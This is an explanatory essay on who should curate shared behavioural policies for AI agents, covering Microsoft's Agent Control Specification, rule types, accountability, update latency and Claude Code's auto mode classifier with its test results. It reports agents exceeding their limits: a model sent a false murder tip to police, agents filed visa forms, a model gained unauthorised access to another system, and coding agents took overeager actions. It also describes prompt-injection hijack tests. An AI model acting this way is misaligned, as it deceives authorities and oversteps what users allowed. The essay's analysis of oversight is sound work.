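# Who should curate and maintain shared behavioural policies for autonomous agents

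## What a shared behavioural policy is and which rules can be shared

An AI agent is a system that works on a task by using software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. A person describes the task in ordinary language, and a language model decides which actions to take, how many and in what order as the work goes on. The tools may include a command line, a web browser, a company database, an email account or a payment service. A tool call is one action the agent has its software carry out, such as running a command, opening a page or sending a message.

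The model can choose badly, and it can follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or a document. Many organisations therefore check tool calls before they run. The check applies a behavioural policy, a set of rules outside the model that determines whether an action goes ahead, stops or waits for a person. An organisation can write all the rules itself, but many take some from a common source, much as computers receive virus definitions from an antivirus company. A rule pack is a published bundle of rules that many deployments install and update from one source. The curator of a shared policy decides which rules to add, keep and remove. The curator could be the company that sells the agent, a volunteer community, a standards body or a regulator. The choice of curator matters because one mistaken rule reaches every deployment that installs the policy.

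Other restraints on agents work differently. Values trained into a model make it less likely to propose a harmful action, whereas a behavioural policy can stop the action after the model has proposed it. A company's terms of use bind the customer, who may lose an account after breaking them, but they do not block the agent's actions. Identity checks establish which agent is making a request and which credentials it may use. However, in *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (Zorz, 2026), the security executive Vinay Thakker says that credential controls do not stop a hijacked agent from misusing its legitimate access.

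### Checking an action before it runs

The easiest place to put a rule is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model. Microsoft objects that nothing enforces such a rule, because it reaches the model in the same stream as user input, retrieved documents and text that an attacker may control. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that a prompt makes a forbidden action less likely but cannot stop the action once the model proposes it.

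Developers can also write checks into the agent's code. These checks give firmer guarantees but are hard for a security team to audit or reuse. Agent frameworks such as LangChain each have their own places to attach checks, so developers must write a separate version of the same rule for each framework. General-purpose policy engines, which evaluate rules written in languages such as Rego and Cedar, give reliable answers about structured data, but they don't specify when to run a check during an agent's work or what information to collect for it.

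On 2 June 2026 Microsoft released the Agent Control Specification (ACS) to fill that gap. (A rival, the Agent Control Standard, had launched six days earlier with the same initials, as Futurum's *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization* notes.) ACS is an open specification with working code that anyone may use. Its central document is the manifest, a file that lists the policies in force and the moments at which the host, the program that runs the agent, must apply them. There are eight such moments, or interception points:

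- `agent_startup`: the configuration and environment, before the agent begins
- `input`: the user's input, before the model receives it
- `pre_model_call`: the full context that is about to go to the model
- `post_model_call`: the model's response, before the host acts on it
- `pre_tool_call`: the tool's name and parameters, before the tool runs
- `post_tool_call`: the tool's output, before it re-enters the model's context
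- `output`: the final response, before it leaves the agent
- `agent_shutdown`: conditions at the end of the session, for logging and audit

At each point that the manifest covers, the host pauses and sends ACS a snapshot of the situation. ACS arranges this into a standard input with five fields: the interception point; the item under examination, such as the arguments of a tool call; the snapshot itself, which can include the user's role, earlier tool calls, the sensitivity of the data so far and any approvals; evidence from classifiers, data-loss detectors or other language models; and a description of the tool, with its clearance level and security labels. The policy engine evaluates the rules against this input and returns a verdict.

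Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* (ACS) defines how the host must respond to each verdict. An "allow" verdict lets the action proceed, and "warn" lets it proceed while the host records or displays a warning. A "deny" verdict requires the host to block the action. An "escalate" verdict requires the host to send the action for approval, or block it if no approval system is available. The version of ACS in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit adds a fifth verdict, "transform", under which the host substitutes an altered value, such as a document with the personal details removed. An error in the ACS runtime produces "deny".

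ACS keeps no memory between checks, so a rule that forbids outside email once the agent has opened a confidential file works only if the host has recorded that the file was opened and included this in the snapshot.

Microsoft illustrates the process with an email agent that must not write to recipients outside the organisation. The manifest names one policy, written in Rego, and attaches it to `pre_tool_call`. It specifies the tool call's arguments as the item to examine and lists a single tool, `send_email`, with the clearance "internal". If the agent proposes a message to an outside address, the host passes ACS the tool's name and the recipient's address before sending anything. The Rego policy classes the recipient as external and returns "deny", so the host does not send the message, whether the model made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions. A host written in Python and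 another written in Node can load the same manifest and reach the same verdict.

### Format, content, enforcement and curation

In the email example, the manifest and the Rego language are the format, the ban on outside recipients is the content, and the ACS engine and the host that applies its verdicts provide the enforcement. Two companies could both use ACS and have no rules in common. A curator is responsible for the content, and agreeing on a format does not determine who the curator is.

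Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* makes policies easy to share because it lets a manifest inherit from parent manifests, listed by file path or web address. A thousand deployments could point to one parent file, and whoever controls that file would in effect curate the rules they share.

Even a well-written rule fails where services don't apply it. Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes a demonstration agent for bank customer support. The rule was that nobody could read or change a sensitive customer's data without verified authorisation. The developers implemented it correctly for deposit accounts, but the services for loans, brokerage and client records were added later and never called the check. In a test with 72 prompts, the agent broke the rule in 8% of cases. A stricter system prompt reduced this to 6%, and an ACS rule covering every service reduced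 it to zero. No version interfered with legitimate requests. The test used synthetic cases and came from the company that makes ACS, and the difference between 8% and 6% is only one or two cases. Even so, the failure clearly arose because three services did not apply the rule.

The reverse can happen too. An engine that works perfectly will enforce a mistaken rule everywhere, and preventing that is the curator's work. It consists of seven jobs, which one body may hold or several may divide. For a rule that blocks a malicious software package, they are:

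- propose: someone notices the package and drafts a rule against it
- admit: someone with authority decides whether the evidence is good enough
- test: someone checks what else the rule would stop
- distribute: someone delivers the rule to every deployment and makes sure that it is genuine
- hear appeals: someone answers the package's author, or a user whose agent has stopped working
- remove: someone withdraws the rule when it is wrong or out of date
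- pay: someone funds all of the above

New rules need careful testing because a rule can look reasonable and still block useful work. Kaptein and colleagues recommend that, before enforcing a new rule, an organisation run it in a mode that only logs what it would have done and compare the log with a representative sample of real tasks. They also want each log entry to record the policy version in force, so that an auditor can later reproduce the decision. An appeal would depend on the same record.

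### Deny-lists and allow-lists

A deny-list blocks the targets or actions it names and permits everything else, while an allow-list permits only those it names. A deny-list tends to produce missed blocks (harmful actions that get through because nobody listed them), and an allow-list tends to produce false blocks (harmless actions that are stopped because nobody listed them).

Many policies combine the two. In Microsoft's *Tutorial 35*, the policy for a customer service agent blocks any action that no rule permits, and its rules let the agent read support tickets and send messages to customers. In addition to this allow-list, the company's security chief has set bans for all agents, including one on exporting personal data.

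Deny-lists are much easier to share than allow-lists. Microsoft's *Policy Files* explains how a code repository inherits its organisation's rules. When two policies are combined, every entry on either deny-list applies, but an allow-list entry applies only if it appears in both. An organisation that adds an outsider's deny-list to its own may therefore block more actions by mistake, but the addition cannot permit anything the organisation had forbidden. If it replaces its own allow-list with an outsider's, the outsider decides what its agents may do. If it keeps only the entries common to both lists, its agents may be allowed too little to do their work.

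### Four kinds of rule

Rules also differ in how much an outsider can know about the situations where they will apply. This divides them into four kinds: rules about known-bad targets, dangerous action patterns, permissions that depend on local context, and forbidden purposes.

A rule about a known-bad target might stop agents from installing a software package that researchers have caught stealing passwords. It relies on an indicator, a machine-readable mark of a known threat, such as a package name, a web address or a file hash (a short code computed from a file's contents). Rules of this kind are the easiest to share, because the package steals passwords from a hospital and a bank alike and the check needs only the arguments of the tool call. But they go out of date. An attacker can publish the same code under another name, and a hijacked website may return to its owner while the rule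 still blocks it.

Dangerous action patterns concern what an action does, whatever its target. For example, the security chief's baseline in Microsoft's tutorial forbids any agent to read stored credentials directly. Such a rule can catch previously unseen attacks. It also stops an agent whose job is to replace expiring passwords, so a shared version needs a way to make exceptions. Community projects such as Agent Threat Rules publish rules of this kind.

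When a permission depends on local context, an outside curator can supply the form of the rule but not its values. The tutorial's customer service agent needs a manager's approval for any refund above $500, but another shop might set the limit at $50 or have no such manager. Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* describes how organisations can set lists of approved models, tools and outbound destinations for their agents in the Foundry service. These lists also depend on the organisation. Kaptein and colleagues propose a library of templates in which a compliance officer picks a pattern, such as approval before a certain type of action, and fills in the particulars without writing code. They propose it for use within one organisation, though nothing in the idea prevents a wider library. The email rule from the ACS example would suit a wider library well,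 because thousands of companies could share the ban on outside recipients and each supply its own list of internal addresses.

Rules that forbid a purpose, such as helping someone stalk another person, are the easiest to state and the hardest to check. An agent that looks up someone's workplace, home address and daily routine may be working for a stalker or for an old friend planning a surprise, and the tool calls may be identical. Checks that rely on structured data do not establish the agent's purpose. One example policy from Kaptein and colleagues requires every agent to have a registered purpose, but it tests only whether someone has filled in the field.

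The usual substitute is a classifier, a model that judges the wording of a request. Microsoft tried one on a related problem with the same demonstration bank agent. Customers used pressure and unproven claims of authority to get what they wanted, and no field in the data separated their requests from honest ones. In 120 new test cases, a hardened prompt and an ACS classifier each eliminated the violations. However, the agent mishandled 47% of the behaviour it should have permitted with the hardened prompt, and 27% with the classifier, which was no worse than before. An error rate of more than a quarter would be hard to defend in a policy that thousands of deployments share. Whoever curates a rule about purposes has to choose the classifier and its sensitivity as well as the wording of the ban, and the classifier may matter more.

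### Rules that depend on earlier steps

The same tool call can be safe in one run and harmful in another. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent with permission to read a database and send email. Reading the database is harmless, and emailing an outside address may be too. But if the agent sends the email after reading the database, it may be sending confidential data out of the company, and inspecting either step alone would not reveal this.

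They express a policy as a function:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent together with its registered details, P is the path (the steps it has completed so far), s\* is the action it now proposes, and Σ is a record of relevant facts about all the agents in the organisation. The result is the probability that the proposed action would break the rule. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action. The result is 0 if that type is on the agent's list and 1 if it is not. Because access control doesn't use P, it must treat the email the same way before and after the database read.

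A rule against data leaks can depend on the agent's path so far. In Kaptein and colleagues' version, each piece of data has a sensitivity label, and the score for any external message is the highest label the agent has accessed, divided by the highest possible label. Suppose a company labels its data from 0 to 4. An outside email at the start of the task scores 0. After the agent opens a record labelled 3, the same email scores 0.75.

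Some rules also depend on Σ. A bank may have to keep the advisers who know about pending deals apart from its traders. If an advisory agent reads deal data and then delegates work to a trading agent, each may stay within its own permissions while together they breach that separation. Three of the paper's eight example policies, such as a check that the agent's definition has not changed since registration, depend only on the agent's registered details and can run before a task begins. The other five need the path. The paper reports no experiments, and all three authors work at Kyvvu, a company developing an engine of this type. However, the database example does not depend on experimental data.

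*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) similarly treats security as a relation between an action and its context, including who authorised the action and for what purpose. For robots, the context is physical. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out that a movement acceptable in simulation may be unsafe on a real machine, or may need approval when people share the space.

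Some rules about earlier steps can still be shared. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to extract tables from two PDF files and to open one issue (a short report) in a named software repository. The text of a PDF should never determine which repository the agent writes to. This rule concerns where a value came from, so a list of permitted tool calls cannot express it. But the rule is not specific to one company, and a curator could publish it for every deployment whose software tracks the origin of each value.

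The data-leak rule is different because it relies on labels that only the organisation can assign. If nobody has labelled the data, the highest label is always 0, every outside email scores 0, and the rule lets all of them through without any sign of a fault. A company that installed the rule from a rule pack might wrongly believe it was protected.

*Sapien* (2026) goes further and argues that fixed policies cannot contain general-purpose agents. For example, an agent should send money only when the user has asked for something that requires it, such as a refund. The paper proposes having a separate language model write a policy from each user's request and enforcing that policy on the agent's tool calls. If this approach prevails, curators will no longer need to maintain shared rules about what suits a task. They will still need to maintain lists of known-bad targets, because a package that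 steals passwords is dangerous whatever the task.

Even a rule that would suit every deployment can have a different effect when combined with an organisation's existing rules. Kaptein and colleagues combine scores by calculating the chance that an action breaks at least one rule, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − π) over all the rules, where π is the score each rule gives the action. Ten rules that each give an action a score of 0.1 produce a combined score of about 0.65, which may be enough to stop an action that no single rule would have stopped. A curator who tests a new rule in isolation will not see this effect, so each organisation has to repeat the logging trial with its own rules in place.

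## Accountability, capture and update speed as tests of a curator

A company can learn how a rule pack works by trying it on its own tasks, but it will probably install next month's rules automatically, without knowing what they will be. So it has to judge the curator as well as the rules. It can ask whether the people affected can hold the curator to account, whether narrow interests could capture the policy, and whether the curator issues new rules while the threats they address still exist.

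### Accountability

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For a shared policy, the actor is the curator, but the forum is harder to identify because several groups have a stake in the rules. Users lose work when a rule stops a harmless action. The owners of websites, packages and tools lose customers when a rule wrongly lists them. Outsiders suffer when a missing rule lets somebody's agent harm them. Users can at least complain to their supplier, but owners and outsiders often have no contract with the curator.

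A curator passes the test if it meets five conditions:

- Published entries and reasons: anyone can look up a rule and find its date, the evidence for it and who admitted it. If some of the evidence would help attackers, an independent reviewer can see it instead.
- Notice: the owner of a listed target hears about the entry when it takes effect, and a user whose agent stops can see which rule stopped it.
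- Appeal: someone who did not admit the rule reconsiders it by a published deadline and explains the decision.
- Correction time: the curator publishes the time from a valid complaint until deployments stop enforcing the mistaken rule, for the slowest cases as well as the typical one.
- Sanction: someone outside the curator can impose a cost for serious or repeated errors, for example by ending a contract, appointing a replacement or levying a fine.

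A curator could meet the first four and still face no penalty for bad decisions. Competition penalises a curator only if deployments can leave in practice. A company whose manifest inherits from a parent file can point it at a different file in minutes, but a company whose agent comes with the vendor's rules built in may have to replace the agent. Outsiders never installed the policy, so they cannot leave it.

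### Capture

The economist George Stigler set out the best-known theory of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally obtain the regulation they want and shape it for their own benefit. A favourable rule may be worth a great deal to a few firms, so they have good reason to lobby for it. The cost is spread across a large public, and each person loses too little to make studying the matter worthwhile.

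Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted strict limits because trucks were taking their short-distance freight, while farmers who owned trucks wanted loose ones. He found looser limits in states where farms had more trucks and where the average railway haul was longer. Pressure from interest groups would produce this pattern, although a correlation between states cannot show how any one legislature decided.

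*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, argues that people diagnose capture too readily. It says a diagnosis needs an account of the public interest that others can dispute, evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and evidence that the industry intended and caused the move. It also treats capture as a matter of degree, which good institutions can limit. By this standard, a curator that blocks a rival of its largest funder has not necessarily been captured, since the rival's product may be dangerous. The requirement of intent suits shared policies less well, because a policy can drift towards the concerns of the people who work on it without anyone planning this, and everyone else is then as badly protected as if the drift had been intended.

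A curator can capture a shared policy through self-dealing, which means favouring its own products. Suppose an agent vendor's deny-list blocks 40 of 2,000 connectors (plug-ins that link an agent to a service) made by rivals (2%) and one of the vendor's own 500 (0.2%). The difference is suspicious, but the vendor may have tested its own connectors more thoroughly before release. A fairer test is to give outside reviewers the evidence from a sample of cases, with the names removed, and compare their decisions with the curator's. The curator passes if it is no more lenient than the reviewers towards its own products and no harsher towards its rivals'.

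A curator with no products may still depend on funders who have them. A non-profit that receives most of its budget from one vendor has a reason to hesitate before listing that vendor's tool, even if the vendor never asks for a favour. It passes the capture test if it publishes its sources of income, could survive the loss of the largest, and has listed funders' products when the evidence justified it. A record of such listings is the most convincing of the three, but a new organisation will not have one.

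Active participants can also dominate a process that is formally open to everyone. Stigler's reasoning applies here too, because the maker of a blocked tool may argue its case for weeks, whereas a user who loses ten seconds a day will not join a mailing list. A useful measure is the share of admitted rules, and of deciding votes, that comes from the few most active organisations. A high share is common in volunteer projects and need not be a problem. The curator fails if these organisations get rules admitted on weaker evidence than others need, or if nobody speaks for the groups that are absent.

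Appeals can increase the dominance of large companies. A large company can contest every entry against it, while a lone developer may not know that an appeal is possible. Publishing the results of appeals by type of appellant would show whether those who appeal repeatedly succeed more often.

### Update latency

Update latency is the time from the first appearance of a threat to the enforcement of a rule against it. It has four parts:

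L = detection + decision + distribution + enforcement

Detection is the time until someone notices the threat, and decision is the time from then until the curator accepts a rule. Distribution is the time the rule takes to reach deployments. Enforcement is the further time before hosts apply it, which can be long if a host loads its policy only at startup and its agent runs all week.

How much latency matters depends on how long threats last. Suppose threat lifetimes follow an exponential distribution with mean T, so that a threat that has survived for an hour has the same expected time left as a new one. Suppose also that each threat does harm at a steady rate while active. The chance that a threat is still active when the rule takes effect, after a latency of L, is e^(−L/T), and a threat that is still active will last another T on average. The list can therefore stop an average of T × e^(−L/T)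 of activity per threat out of a total of T, which is a share of e^(−L/T).

The table gives this share for two example threats: a short-lived malicious web page and a technique that attackers use for weeks.

| Latency (L) | Mean lifetime 60 minutes | Mean lifetime 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 61% | 99.9% |
| 180 minutes | 5% | 99.6% |
| 2 days | practically 0% | 94% |

A two-day review would make a list of short-lived pages useless, but it would reduce the possible effect of a rule against the longer-lived technique by only about 6%. No single latency can therefore be the pass mark for every rule. To stop at least half of the activity, L must be less than about 0.7 × T, or 42 minutes for threats that last an hour on average.

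Which part of the latency a curator shortens also matters. Suppose the 180 minutes consist of 120 for detection, 45 for decision, 10 for distribution and 5 for enforcement. Instant distribution would raise the share of activity the list can stop from 5% to only 6%, whereas halving the detection time would raise it to 14%. The mean latency can also mislead. If half the rules take 10 minutes and the other half 350, the mean is still 180 minutes, but the list can stop about 42% of the activity. A curator should therefore publish the mean and range of its latencies, and report each of the four parts separately.

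The formula gives an upper limit for threats that behave as it assumes, because it also assumes that the curator eventually finds every threat and that the rule works. The limit is too high if attackers do most of their damage in the first few minutes. It can be too low for slow lists, since a few threats may last far longer than the average.

### Speed and due process

Fast rules have an opposite cost. Take an illustrative policy that covers a million agents, each making 200 checked tool calls a day, and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the calls:

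1,000,000 × 200 × 0.005 = 1,000,000 wrong blocks a day

Each agent would have one wrong block a day on average. If one call in 100,000 were harmful, there would be 2,000 harmful calls a day, and even a policy that caught them all would make 500 wrong blocks for every correct one. If one wrong block in a thousand led to an appeal, the curator would receive 1,000 appeals a day. Many would probably concern the same few entries, since a single mistake about a popular package can stop thousands of agents. The curator can make the appeals manageable by grouping them by entry and starting with the entries that stop the most work.

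Careful review before a rule takes effect would prevent some of these errors, but it slows the decision. If a curator gave the owner of a suspicious page 24 hours to reply, a threat that lasts an hour on average would almost certainly be over before the rule took effect. Advance notice would also prompt a real attacker to move to another address.

A provisional entry eases the conflict. The rule takes effect at once on limited evidence, the curator notifies the owner at the same time, and the entry lapses after a fixed period unless a reviewer confirms it. Rule 65 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure similarly lets a judge issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if the harm would otherwise be immediate and irreparable. The order normally expires within 14 days, and the other side can ask the court to lift it sooner.

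In the one-hour threat example, a provisional entry after 30 minutes could stop 61% of the activity, compared with 5% if the rule had to wait for a review that finished after 180 minutes. If provisional entries expired after a day, a mistaken one would do at most a day's damage. They can also rest on weaker evidence than a permanent rule. If leaving a real threat alone for a day does nine times as much harm as blocking a harmless target for a day, a provisional block is worthwhile once the chance that the target is harmful exceeds 10%.

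Provisional entries work only if someone reviews them. A curator that renews them automatically makes them permanent on weak evidence. A company could also repeatedly file false reports against a competitor, so a second entry against the same target should need better evidence than the first. On an allow-list, by contrast, only removals should be provisional, because a provisional addition would let an unchecked target through.

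### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic was running a test in which the model made up tasks for randomly selected web pages and performed them. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send in tips. The model filled in the form, claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description of the perpetrator. It gave no name or contact details, according to Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026). The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators.

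The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, a date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the submission. The police put the delay in detecting and reporting it at two months and called it "unacceptable".

For the test, Anthropic had prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). These prohibitions did not exclude forms in general, so even a policy engine that enforced them perfectly might have let the tip through.

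A ban on submitting any form would have stopped it, but would be a poor shared rule, since Anthropic itself suggests form-filling as a simple first task for users of Claude's browser extension. A narrower rule could block test runs from submitting forms to live websites that the tester does not control. Anthropic was in the best position to write this rule because it knew that the run was a test. A community or standards body could have published a template, but Anthropic's software would still have had to signal to the policy engine that a test was under way.

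Another possible rule would require a person to approve any submission to the police, emergency services, courts or immigration authorities. It would suit almost every deployment, and a vendor, a community, a standards body or a regulator could have written it. Governments would be well placed to supply the list of official addresses. Under ACS, an unattended test with no approval system would have stopped at the form. Stan also reports that Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form, which the same rule could have caught. A real witness who used an agent to contact the police would have to confirm the message once.

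A rule against lying to the police would be as hard to check as a rule about purposes, though a classifier that saw the whole run might have detected that there was no human witness.

Anthropic gave its account in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. It had notified each government agency involved, and it turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. This meets part of the accountability test, though very late. The police had no way to discover the source of the tip themselves, and their only sanction was public criticism. Stan reports that White House officials have since said AI companies must notify affected parties.

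Anthropic also wrote the instructions, ran the test and judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". That is a conflict of interest, but there is no sign that the company left forms out of its prohibitions for its own benefit. An oversight seems more likely, and would not be capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard.

Faster distribution alone would not have helped, because no suitable rule existed. The harmful action was a single tool call, completed when the model submitted the form. A rule written in response could only prevent a repetition, and nobody could write one until someone had noticed the tip. To stop the first case, a curator would have had to foresee that agents might send false reports to the authorities.

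Detection can be slow even for a company that holds all the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an incident in January 2026 in which a model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system. Anthropic did not identify the incident until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the relevant set. It then searched about 481 million, of which an initial filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

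Anthropic has also built a real-time classifier that, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, blocks an action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access, so it would probably have missed the false tip, since the test was supposed to use live web pages. An outside curator would have been even less likely to notice the tip, because it would have had neither Anthropic's transcripts nor the police department's spam folder.

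## Vendor-controlled policies

The company that sells an agent can do most of a curator's work itself by writing the agent's behavioural policy and shipping it as part of the product. A well-documented example is Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, which runs commands on a developer's computer. Its default setting is now auto mode, in which a classifier checks the agent's actions against rules Anthropic wrote.

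Claude Code used to ask users before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, users saw so many of these prompts that they stopped paying close attention to them. The alternatives were a sandbox (an isolated environment that takes work to set up) or no checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode's classifier as an optional preview for customers on its Team plan.

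### How auto mode reaches a decision

Many tool calls never reach the classifier. Claude Code first checks any fixed rules that the user or their employer has set for particular commands. If none applies, it generally lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, where the developer can review the changes afterwards. The classifier reviews most of the rest, including web requests, operating system commands and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

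The classifier is a language model that is separate from the agent and works in two stages. The first stage is quick, answers only yes or no, and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the same information before making the final decision. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, because they could mislead the classifier, and the contents of files and web pages, because they could contain an attacker's instructions.

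Anthropic instructs the classifier through a template that is the same for every customer except for three slots they can edit. The template explains how to work out what an action would actually do, how to tell whether the user authorised it, and in what order to apply the rules. Anything the agent chooses to do on its own counts as unauthorised until the user agrees. A request to "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of the code) therefore does not permit the agent to delete a batch of them.

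One slot describes the environment, meaning the code repositories, domains and services that count as inside the organisation. Another contains the block rules, and the last contains exceptions to them. Anthropic fills all three with defaults, and at launch these included more than twenty block rules in four groups:

- destroying or leaking data, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk
- weakening security, such as turning off logs or changing the agent's own permissions
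- crossing trust boundaries, such as running code from an unfamiliar source or searching for passwords the user never supplied
- bypassing review or affecting other people, such as releasing software straight to customers or altering jobs the agent did not start

Most of these rules concern dangerous action patterns, and the environment slot supplies the local facts they need.

### What an organisation can change

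Anthropic has since split the block rules into soft and hard ones. A user can override a soft block by asking for the exact action, but no request overrides a hard block (or "hard deny"). The built-in hard block covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

| Type of rule | What can override it during an auto mode session |
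|---|---|
| Fixed deny rule set by the organisation | nothing |
| Hard block | nothing |
| Soft block | a specific request from the user, or a written exception |

An organisation can write its own entries for any list in ordinary language. If it includes the marker "$defaults", it keeps Anthropic's entries and receives later changes to them. If it leaves the marker out, its own list replaces Anthropic's. A company that wrote three soft blocks and forgot the marker would lose all the built-in soft blocks, including the one on production releases.

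Claude Code combines the organisation's entries with each developer's, and a developer's exception can override the organisation's soft block. Anthropic describes the combination as "additive, not a hard policy boundary". A company that wants a firm ban can use a fixed deny rule in its centrally managed settings, which Claude Code applies before it runs the classifier. The same settings can turn auto mode off, according to Anthropic's guide to permissions.

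Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists what the classifier blocks and allows by default, and a command in Claude Code prints the full rules. When the classifier blocks an action, the user can usually see the name of the rule, approve a retry and report a mistake. This is more than many curators offer. But the list does not give the evidence for each rule or name the person who approved it, and the guide sets no deadline for answering a report.

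### Anthropic's engineering tests

Before the launch, Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of tool calls. The first contained 10,000 real calls from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. The second contained 52 overeager actions, also from employees' sessions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised while trying to help. The third contained 1,000 attempts to leak data, which Anthropic generated for the test.

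| Test set | Error measured | Quick stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | false blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | missed blocks | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | missed blocks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The false-block rate is low, and a false block in auto mode usually causes little disruption because the agent receives the refusal and looks for another way to do the task. The 17% is much less certain because it represents about nine actions out of 52, and a sample of that size is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it excludes harm that nobody noticed.

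In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic says auto mode is better than having no checks, but may be worse for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

### The study with 1,053 testers

Few people read every permission prompt carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study meant to measure how few. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding exercise. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even when approved.

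The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that auto mode let through, so neither caught the remaining 110. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed the same.

The gap is too large to be chance, but it does not apply to every kind of work. The testers used an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, though knowing they were being evaluated should have made them more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas real overeager actions are often hard to tell from what the user wanted. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The result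 therefore has to be read with the false-block rate from the engineering tests.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and they may have kept manual approval for riskier work, which could explain some or all of the difference.

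### Tests by other organisations

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, worked with Anthropic for two weeks and inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

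Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios containing hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Attempts against OpenAI's agent, Codex, succeeded 5.83% of the time with its automatic reviewer switched on, though OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

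The zero is little evidence of how well the classifier works, because recent Claude models fell for only 0.09% of the attacks without any checks. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ajar* that a test cannot show whether the checker would have allowed the attacker's action if the agent never proposes it. They instead tested five defences, including auto mode, by sending unneeded tool calls directly to the checker, and found that the defences left widely different amounts of unnecessary access open.

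Anthropic ran, commissioned or took part in every test described so far except that one. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), reviewing earlier work, objects that vendors' own tests cover one agent on a closed set of cases. A test by university researchers in November 2026 produced much less favourable results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues gave Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files. The correct answer often depended on a limit that the request left out, such as deleting only the user's own files.

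Claude Code's checker approved 13 of the 24 out-of-scope actions its agent proposed (54%). Codex's checker approved 78 of 84 (93%), and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%). The three checkers blocked between 10% and 37% of the authorised actions. The researchers found no significant difference between how often any of the checkers blocked authorised and unauthorised actions.

These figures do not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the benchmark is deliberately ambiguous. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits to each request and resubmitted the same actions. Miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false blocks also fell. When the agents repeated the tasks from the start with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Substituting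 a stronger model from the same vendor gave no comparable improvement.

The added sentences were complete and correct because they came from the benchmark's own answers, but a busy user's instructions may not be. Still, the experiment shows a limit to what a vendor knows. Anthropic can provide a place to record who owns which files, but only the customer can fill it in.

### Why the default matters

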